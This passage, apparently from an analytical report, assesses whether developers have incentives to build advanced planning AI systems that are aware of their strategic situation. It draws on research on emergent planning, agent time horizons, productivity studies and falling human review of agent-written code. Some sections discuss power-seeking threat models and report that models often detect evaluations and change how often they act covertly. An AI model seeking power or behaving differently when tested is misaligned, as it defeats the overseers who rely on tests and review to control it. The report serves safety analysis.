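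| Approval predictor | Forecasts whether a panel of human judges would call the plan legal and ethical |
| Assigner | Divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems |

Suppose this is the company that makes bicycle locks. The proposer generates thousands of plans, including a cheaper lock, a second factory and an exclusive contract with the only supplier of a certain steel. The earnings predictor rates the contract highest, because competitors could no longer get the steel. If the approval predictor predicts that the judges will accept it, the assigner assigns other systems to draft the contract and approach the supplier.

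Together, the four components choose actions for their effect on earnings, even if none of them has higher earnings as its own goal. They use a model that includes the benefits of controlling a rival's supplies, so the system as a whole plans with strategic awareness, as the company designed it to. If it outperformed the best human executives and did the job more or less without people, it would be an APS system.

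Dividing the job doesn't remove the problem of giving a system the right goals, either. The approval predictor forecasts what judges would say, and judges can be wrong about whether a plan is legal. Among thousands of plans, some will score well because the earnings forecast is mistaken or because the harm is hard for judges to spot. The more plans the proposer generates, the more such plans it is likely to produce.

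The company could put people between the components, for instance by having its board approve each plan before the assigner sees it. If the board examines the plans properly, people are still doing part of the chief executive's job. But Carlsmith, like Branwen, expects pressure to remove such steps as AI gets faster. He also notes that if a step places no real limit on the system, it may not matter whether a person or a machine does it.

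Drexler would reply that strategy leaves enough time for people to decide. Even in a hurry, he says, a leader could look over a set of good options and quickly pick one by instinct. That might be fast enough to keep up with competitors, but it would be a poor check on the system, which would have supplied every option. His argument works best for large, infrequent decisions, such as whether to build a factory. It gives companies less reason to keep people involved in the many smaller decisions that follow.

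### What modular systems still offer

A modular system may be safer than a single planner even if the two plan equally well. The lock company could test its earnings predictor on old plans whose results it already knows, without running the other components. Drexler suggests further precautions, such as limiting the information each component receives and having independent systems criticise one another's proposals. People could also read a plan as it passes between components, whereas in a single neural network it might exist only as numbers that nobody can interpret.

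The reviewer of Carlsmith's report thought the difference between modular and unified systems might be extremely important. Building the International Space Station took thousands of people with different skills and many separate pieces of software, and the reviewer expected automated engineering to be fairly modular too. If so, the most serious problems might come from how developers connect their systems rather than how they train each one. Lessons from institutional design might then be more useful than comparisons with human psychology, and keeping people involved would look more promising. The reviewer was tentatively more optimistic about a world in which power-seeking arises only when many systems interact, and Carlsmith agreed.

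But Carlsmith also points out that if developers can't write the components by hand, they will have to train them, and much of the thinking may then happen inside components that nobody understands. Developers might reduce this problem by giving each component a limited, short-term task. He doesn't think modularity matters much in itself, because a neural network whose parts specialise in different tasks is no safer unless the division helps people understand or control it. Drexler warns that connected services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

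These benefits mostly affect the later premises of Carlsmith's argument, because they concern how hard it is to make planning systems safe and to correct them when they go wrong. Modularity counts against the incentive premise mainly when people keep doing enough of the work that the combined system doesn't qualify as an APS system.

### How fast organisations change

Some researchers expect AI's effects to arrive slowly for reasons unrelated to planning. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but new drugs will still need clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and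 safety risks. They want researchers to ask how to make these trials faster instead of treating the delay as fixed.

Narayanan and Kapoor had set out a similar view in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper that compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect adoption in safety-critical areas to lag decades behind invention.

These delays affect simple and planning systems alike. They help determine when AI's value arrives, but are weak evidence of whether the work needs planning. While they last, they can also hide the difference between the two kinds of system. Suppose a new drug takes three years to find and seven to test. Simple tools cut the search to one year, and a planning system cuts it to six months. The drug then arrives after 8 years with the tools and 7.5 with the planning system, about 6% sooner. If reforms cut testing to one year,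 the totals would be 2 years and 1.5 years, a difference of 25%. The planning system would then be much more attractive to a drug company, even though it was no better at finding drugs than before.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This bears more directly on how useful agents are compared with simpler systems, because planning should help most with open-ended work such as research and business strategy. If today's agents are weak at such work, their advantage over simpler systems may be smaller than the case for planning suggests. But simpler systems may be even worse at it, so agents' failures alone don't show that planning adds little.

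## The case that planning systems will appear even if they are not specially useful

The arguments so far assume that developers will add planning only if it is worth the trouble. But developers may get planning whether or not they want it, because the cheapest ways of making AI capable may also produce systems that plan and understand their own situation. In that case, how useful planning is compared with the alternatives would matter less than either side supposes.

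The incentive would then be like that of the carpenters in Carlsmith's example, who make flammable tables only because flammable wood is cheapest. This kind of incentive lasts only as long as the difference in cost, so the carpenters would switch if someone invented a cheap fireproof board. They wouldn't switch if people were buying the tables as firewood. That case is closer to the claim that planning itself makes AI valuable.

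Planning systems could appear in two ways even if planning isn't specially useful. Developers might find that training one general planning system is the cheapest way to automate many tasks, including tasks that don't need planning. A system trained for something else might also learn to plan, whether or not its developers notice. Carlsmith counts both as incentives to build APS systems, although the second gives developers no reason to build one.

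### One general system for many jobs

Training a separate system for every task requires data on each one, and Carlsmith suspects that there is little data for most useful tasks. A developer could instead train one system broadly enough that it learns new tasks from very little data. Carlsmith imagines training it alongside other agents in simulated environments, or through something like evolution, until it plans well and has a broad picture of how the world works. The developer would then adapt it to particular jobs.

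Suppose a narrow tool costs $5 million per task, while a general system costs $300 million once, plus $1 million per task to adapt it. Beyond 75 tasks, the general system is cheaper. At 200 tasks, it costs $500 million, compared with $1 billion for the narrow tools. The developer then has a strong incentive to build the general system, even if every narrow tool would work just as well.

Developers have largely taken this route, although they usually train a model to predict text first. A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the company's earlier K3 model with much more reinforcement learning, run jointly across hundreds of kinds of task. In one internal test, the model worked on a simulated human that kept falling over, and eventually got it to walk for 11.2 seconds. When changing the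 rewards didn't fix the figure's arm movements, the model ran experiments on the simulator.

However, a general system doesn't have to plan, since it could in principle be a huge collection of habits. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reach many different multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, whatever its design or training. This makes such an agent less likely to be a collection of habits.

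The proof works by offering the agent choices between two goals. A competent agent tends to choose the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choices reveal how likely each action is to have each result. Suppose that, for every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If an action really has a certain result with probability p, an observer can recover that probability from the agent's choices with an error of at most

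√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, suppose an action works half the time and an agent is at least half as successful as the best possible one. If the agent can handle goals of up to 6 steps, the error in the action's estimated success rate is at most 45 percentage points, which is hardly informative. At 101 steps, the error is at most 10 points. An agent that can handle goals with many steps must therefore have accurate information about the results of its actions.

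The original proof assumes that the agent can see its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can only partly see, and to less general agents.

This gets developers only part of the way to an APS system. The information could be implicit in an agent's habits without the agent ever using it to compare plans. The model also doesn't have to cover anything beyond the environment in which the agent pursues its goals, so a warehouse robot could be excellent at long jobs and have no information about who might switch it off. Richens and colleagues proved that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, so a developer who sticks to very short tasks could avoid it.

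### What training data teach a system about itself

Strategic awareness comes more directly from training data. Carlsmith points out that it is hard to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation when it is trained on huge amounts of internet text. The text describes companies, laws, data centres and AI itself, and a system has to learn a good deal about all of them to predict it well. A system may also infer facts that nobody meant to give it. For instance, it might work out from a company's emails about software budgets which manager could cancel its contract.

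Researchers have mostly measured something narrower called situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of asking a model to reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes a much larger test, with over 13,000 questions in seven categories. It also reports a 2023 experiment in which models passed a test after training on a description of it but no examples, so what a model reads about its situation can change what it does.

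Models can also often tell when someone is testing them, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would correctly identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

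A model could recognise tests by their wording without knowing what it would gain by passing, so recognising tests falls well short of strategic awareness. The evidence on whether models act on what they know about tests is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that one group of researchers changed how often a model acted covertly by editing remarks about testing into or out of its written reasoning. Another group made similar edits to the reasoning of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found at most small effects on their answers.

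### Planning that nobody programmed

A system might also learn to plan because planning helps it score well in training, even if its developers were aiming at something else. Carlsmith adds that the developers might not be able to tell whether the system is planning.

The clearest demonstration comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied a neural network that had learned the game from rewards, with no built-in planner or model of the rules. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the network's later moves and box pushes from its internal activity. Together, these predictions formed routes from the boxes to the targets, and the routes improved when the researchers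 made the network wait before moving.

The researchers then changed the internal activity so that it represented a longer route. In levels where the network could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, this change made it take the long path and still solve the puzzle in up to 98.8% of cases. Random changes of similar size at the same layer worked about 28% of the time. Getting the network to push a box along a longer route worked less often, with success rates between 56% and 81%.

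So a system can learn to plan without anyone programming it to. But Sokoban rewards planning heavily, and the network's grid-like memory suited the game. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

Text prediction is a better test because it doesn't obviously require planning. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it". Before writing the next line, the model internally represented the word "rabbit", which it then used to end the line. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

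That study covered only a few examples from one model. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 others, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They altered each model's internal activity at a single point near the end of the first line to push it towards a different rhyme. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed at all, and the words leading up to it changed too. In one case, "where true joy will sing" became "bathed in a golden light". The researchers concluded that such planning is universal, though weaker in small models.

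Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write both that word and earlier words that prepare for it. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Of the five sizes they studied closely, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. In couplets, they could change the rhyme that the larger models wrote, but the new words before the rhyme didn't prepare for it any better than the old ones. Planning several words ahead was rare.

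A model can also contain information about a later word without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced that activity with activity from a different couplet. The replacement changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in every other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, because those models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line.

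Text prediction therefore seems to produce some planning, but in these models that planning rarely extends beyond a phrase. The leading models of late 2026 may well plan more. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, and they suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage it further. During reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, whereas during text prediction it gets the correct text to continue from even if it failed to prepare for a word.

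Carlsmith doesn't require plans to be about the outside world, so a model that chose its words this way might barely count as a planner. It would still fall far short of an APS system, because a plan to reach "rabbit" involves no knowledge of power. Accidental planning also matters less than it did in 2021, since companies now deliberately train agents to carry out long tasks.

### Leaving an ability out

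If an unwanted ability comes with the training, a developer can try to leave it out, as Moonshot tried to do with hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it more, although the company hadn't set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks.

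The company's test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model supplies. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier K3 solved 33.3%. The removals doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3.

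The most likely explanation is that writing an exploit takes mostly general coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The filtering may also have missed some relevant material. Moonshot only wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, so a developer determined to remove the ability might have removed more.

Hacking is only an analogy for planning. A developer can find and remove documents and exercises about hacking, but planning appears in recipes, novels, court judgments and almost any long task. That suggests planning would be harder to filter out, though Moonshot didn't test this. Developers also have other ways to limit planning, such as training only on short tasks. Strategic awareness may be closer to hacking, since a developer could remove documents about AI companies and about shutting systems down. The system might still infer much of that information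 from ordinary history and business news.

Moonshot could count successful exploits, but a developer who removed planning would need more than a test score to know whether the system had stopped planning or had just become worse at its work.

### How much the by-products matter

A sceptic can accept most of this evidence and still doubt that APS systems will arise as by-products. The planning in the rhyming experiments was weak, and researchers found it with fairly simple tools. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five small components. Developers who can find accidental planning might be able to remove it, or at least decide not to use the system.

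But in these experiments the researchers knew what to look for. A couplet has a rhyme at a known place, and Sokoban has a limited number of moves. Nobody has a similar list of the plans a system might form while running a company's purchasing department. Hanna and Ameisen call this kind of monitoring a significant technical challenge, and the tools they used were scarce for large models.

Whether developers could train planning away depends partly on why it appeared. Carlsmith expects accidental planning to be more likely the more useful planning is. If planning helps a great deal with the task, removing it will make the system worse, so developers will be reluctant to do so. If it helps very little, training is less likely to produce it, and removing it should hurt performance less. The by-product argument is therefore weakest when planning systems have low comparative usefulness, which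 is the case where it would be needed.

The argument from cost doesn't have this weakness. Even if planning added nothing to most of the 200 tasks in the earlier example, the general system would still be half the price. The argument could fail if someone found the equivalent of the fireproof board, a cheap way to train general systems that don't plan or don't know much about power. Scientist AI is one attempt to find it.

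Another objection is that a system able to plan may have no objectives of its own. Claude 3.5 Haiku could aim for "rabbit" without wanting anything once the poem was finished. This is a good reason to doubt that such a system would seek power, but it is a weaker objection to the incentive premise, because Carlsmith's definition doesn't require lasting objectives. A general model that plans only when a customer asks could still be an APS system if it had the other two properties.

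## What the record of AI agents shows about their usefulness

There is now a record of what AI agents can finish, what their users gain and how closely those users supervise them. The dispute over the incentive premise is about the narrower question of whether planning lets a system do valuable work that simpler systems can't. The most direct test is to give the same work to a planning system and to the best system that doesn't plan, but researchers have rarely done this. They usually compare agents with people, or people who use AI with people who don't. Agents can look very useful in both comparisons even if a simpler system would have done just as well.

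### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, a method it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

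p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b is how sharply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon.

If an agent has a horizon of 27 hours and b is 1, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 6 hours 45 minutes, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. This is why a company might still check the work of an agent with a long horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks to measure them accurately.

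*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, the longest horizon was about an hour and the doubling time was about seven months. If the current rate lasted another year, the longest horizon would grow tenfold, to some 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

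A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people in METR's tests start with little or no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new freelancer two hours. An employee who already knew the code might need much less time.

Agents' successes are also uneven across tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer who can't tell in advance which tasks the agent will get right may have to check all of its work.

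The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those human times as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which could turn a 27-hour horizon into 12 or 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI systems have almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

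Customers also want more than code that passes a test. The coding company Cognition built the FrontierCode benchmark to grade an AI's code changes on whether the project's maintainers would accept them. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how the grading covers correct behaviour, damage to other parts of the program, style and the project's conventions. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on the current version, FrontierCode 2.0, which was the best score in Anthropic's comparison.

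Agents do worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found progress on tasks that are hard to score, but progress may be fastest where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easy for developers to use reinforcement learning.

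Agents do best on work where they can try something, see whether it passes and try again. A long horizon on such work could come from good planning or from correcting mistakes quickly and persistently. The difference matters for Carlsmith's argument because he expects planning to be most valuable where trial and error isn't possible.

Results from inside AI companies are more modest than the horizons suggest. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers changed what they delegated over this period, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task.

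Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly two hours and an 80% horizon of about a quarter of an hour. This fit uses only two points, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmark scores are 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. His benchmark figures are extrapolated from a different index, and some of the tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible for anyone. Even so, gaps this large are a good reason not to estimate a company's likely savings from a time horizon.

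### Agents against fixed pipelines

A controlled test of planning would compare a fixed pipeline, in which programmers choose the steps in advance and the model carries out each one, with an agent, in which the model chooses the steps as it goes. Both would use the same model, tasks and budget.

In 2024, Agentless, a fixed pipeline built by Xia, Deng and colleagues, outperformed the open-source agents of the time at repairing reported faults in open-source software. A language model narrowed down the location of each fault from files to functions to lines, then wrote several possible repairs, and the pipeline ran tests to help choose one. The model never decided what to do next. Agentless repaired 32% of the 300 faults in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, at about $0.70 each.

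That lead didn't last. In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reported that o3-mini, using the Agentless pipeline, solved 39% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark. A slightly different version of o3-mini solved 61% using OpenAI's own tools, which let the model edit files and debug its work repeatedly.

The reversal suggests that whether a model is more useful when it chooses its own steps depends on how good the model is. A weak model may waste many of the steps it chooses, so it does better with a sensible sequence that someone else has chosen, while a stronger model can make better use of the freedom. If so, the 2024 comparisons understate what planning adds to today's systems, and today's comparisons may understate what it will add to later ones.

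But the o3-mini comparison doesn't isolate planning. The agent could repeatedly run its code, read the error message and change the code. This helps a lot even if a system never looks more than one step ahead, and programmers could get much of the same benefit by adding a loop to a fixed pipeline. An agent does plan, in a small way, when it opens a file because it expects to find the cause of a fault there. Nobody can tell from the two scores how much of the 22-point difference came from this kind of planning and how much came from the repeated attempts.

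OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training. These comparisons are best treated as historical, since they don't show how well an equally modern pipeline would do on the work companies now give to agents.

Success rates can also mislead about where planning adds most. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. A simple monitoring program could probably do some of the checks too, by raising an alarm when a number leaves its normal range. If simple software can do almost none of the inference coding, the agents' comparative usefulness may be higher there, despite their lower success rate. That depends on how long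 engineers take to spot the failures.

People's choices between tools are another clue. For the first few months after OpenAI released Codex, its coding agent, its staff used ChatGPT as their default AI tool for work. They have since moved heavily towards agents, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a wider move from chat and web search to delegated work. Many of these people could have kept using chat, so they presumably found agents better for some tasks. But OpenAI's staff aren't typical customers, and a chatbot isn't the strongest alternative to an agent. A well-built pipeline might be, but few office workers have one.

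### What the extra output is worth

Unlike benchmarks, field studies can measure what happens when an organisation adopts AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the developers' productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have been accepted).

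Output did double on a slightly different measure, which counts every pull request. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, based on the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months. The extra work doesn't seem to have been padding, since the typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

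Some of the increase in developers' output may have had causes other than AI. To account for this, He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. They could do this because developers started at different times. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the usage levels of April 2026. About 12 percentage points of this came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest was associated with accumulated use.

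Two other methods, which compare each new user only with developers who hadn't yet started, gave average gains of 14% and 18%. Neither is statistically significant at the 5% level, although the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. The benefit was also larger in code repositories created since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, which could be due to chance).

The company was an unusually favorable setting for AI. It put no limit on how much AI its developers used, so He and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Its monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. The higher figure is still only about $20 per pull request, which is little compared with a developer's pay.

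However, the study compares AI with no AI. The developers first used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and then mostly Claude Code. The switch might have shown what a more independent agent adds, but it coincided so closely with the company's new target that the researchers couldn't separate their effects. Simpler tools also help. In randomised trials cited by He and colleagues, developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI. If a tool that only completes lines of code raised output by 25% and an agent raised it by 46%, developers would produce only about 17% more with the agent than with the simpler tool (1.46/1.25 ≈ 1.17). The smaller figure is the relevant one for comparing the two tools' usefulness.

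Pull requests aren't the final product, either. At this company, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to read. In Branwen's terms, people had become the slow part of the process. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, but He and colleagues stress that their data can't show what the added code was worth. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merge agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, but pull requests from four of the five agents studied get more comments. People may give agents easier work, which would explain the faster merging.

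The gains are smaller still in what reaches customers. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. This roughly fits Kapoor and colleagues' argument that organisations limit the value of AI, but it might also mean that much of the extra code did little that anyone wanted. Agents will become more valuable as organisations adapt if the first explanation is right, but may not if the second is.

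Models also improve faster than studies like these can be completed. The newest Claude model covered by He and colleagues was Opus 4.6. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that adapts an AI model, and randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result. If other work sped up as much, a field study that ended in April would already be badly out of date. But the experiment covered a single task with an exact score, and both groups used capable agents, so it doesn't separate planning from the other improvements between the two models.

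Ordinary paid work is a harder test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities. A model that misses that standard can still save an employee hours of work, but it can't yet replace the employee. Much of the value people expect from planning systems depends on replacing employees, or nearly replacing them.

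AI companies' revenue gives a much more favourable picture. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July. Customers clearly find the products useful. But the total includes chatbots and other uses of the same models as well as agents, so it can't show how much people pay for planning. Some companies might also be paying for agents they hope to use well later.

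The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that investment in AI, through the building of data centres, has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. He calls the signs of productivity gains from the use of AI "debatable and not large". National statistics can miss large gains in one occupation. Even a doubling of programmers' output would barely change them if programmers are a small part of the workforce and most of the extra code never reaches a customer. Weak productivity figures therefore count against the claim that agents have already transformed the economy, but hardly count against the incentive premise, because a developer needs only enough paying customers, or enough use for the agents in its own work.

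In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, The Rundown AI reports. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The choice was hypothetical, but respondents were describing tools they use every day. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR judged that help from AI probably explains most of the acceleration, but the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

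If AI speeds up AI research even half as much as METR's figure suggests, the leading developers have a strong incentive to build better agents, whatever happens in the rest of the economy. But the incentive would be to build agents that are good at research, and an agent can be good at research without understanding much about power.

### How much people let agents do alone

Companies report on AI autonomy in different ways. Google DeepMind said in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The company studied by He and colleagues recorded how many pull requests had a human reviewer,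 though it wasn't trying to measure autonomy.

| Where and when | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Code changes that needed no human steering or contribution | about 12% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Research and development work that Claude led under supervision | 26% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Delegated tasks of four to eight human hours that agents finished without intervention | 35% |
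| The company in He and colleagues' study, April 2026 | Pull requests that no human reviewed | about 32% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the companies because each company measures something different. OpenAI counts only tasks that somebody chose to delegate, while Google counts all code changes. The Rundown AI points out that Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

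Engineers may also step in when an agent doesn't need help, because they have changed their mind or want to understand the code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months involved at least one intervention. Those tasks succeeded, so the agents were useful even though they weren't autonomous. An agent that needs one correction in an eight-hour job may save nearly as much time as one that needs none.

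The review figures are the most worrying for anyone who relies on human approval. Before AI took over most of the coding, a person reviewed 89% of pull requests at the company. By the end of the study, that share had fallen to 68%, and the share with a written human comment had fallen from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84%. Human review declined because there was too much code to read, without anyone having to decide that agents deserved more autonomy. Carlsmith and Branwen both expected this pressure.

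Something similar may be happening at OpenAI. Its agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers run at least four agents at once at their daily peak. A researcher can't follow every step of four agents working at once.

People have so far made most of the larger decisions. OpenAI sorted its agents' text by type of research work, and high-level planning, such as deciding which projects to pursue, remained a minimal share. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. But the researchers OpenAI interviewed also criticised the agents' judgement about research. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, came from humans, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

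### How close present systems come to the APS definition

Agentic planning is the easiest of Carlsmith's three properties to find in present systems. Coding agents that change their steps when a test fails come close enough to meet his lenient definition. People choose the project, but a system can still plan towards an objective someone else has given it.

Whether present systems have advanced capabilities depends on the field. Carlsmith's standard is outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power. METR compares agents with skilled professionals who have about five years' experience on average, so even a clear win in its tests wouldn't meet that standard. The case is stronger in mathematics, where AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and Carlsmith lists scientific research among his examples. He also lists hacking, and OpenAI said in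 September that it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical abilities in that area. Studies of agents at work offer little evidence that AI outperforms the best people in business, politics or persuasion. The failures on Epoch's tasks suggest that AI doesn't yet match a competent employee in some office work.

Strategic awareness is much harder to judge from this record. Today's models contain the necessary information, but neither time horizons nor counts of pull requests show whether they use it when they plan. An agent repairing a program mostly needs a model of that program. We could learn more from how agents behave when something blocks their way, and the safety incidents of 2026 include some such cases.

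It is also unclear whether any system combines all three properties in the same task. A model proving a theorem may plan brilliantly and outperform every mathematician but, like AlphaGo, have no use for facts about power. The same model might later use those facts to help a sales team plan a negotiation, but do it no better than an experienced salesperson. If an APS system must show all three properties in the same task, neither example qualifies, and present agents probably fall short in most commercial uses. If a system can instead qualify by showing each property in a different task, the best present agents may already do so.

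This leaves a gap in the evidence for the incentive premise. Most of the measured value comes from software, where strategic awareness seems to add little. It should add most in jobs such as negotiating, managing people and running a business, but success in those jobs is slow to appear and hard to score, and agents have the shortest record there.

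## Whether usefulness leads developers to deploy systems despite known risks

Companies already use agents whose work nobody fully checks, but the agents' known mistakes mostly waste time or break software. A system that might try to take power from people is a far more serious risk. A developer that knew about that risk could decide not to deploy the system, however useful it was.

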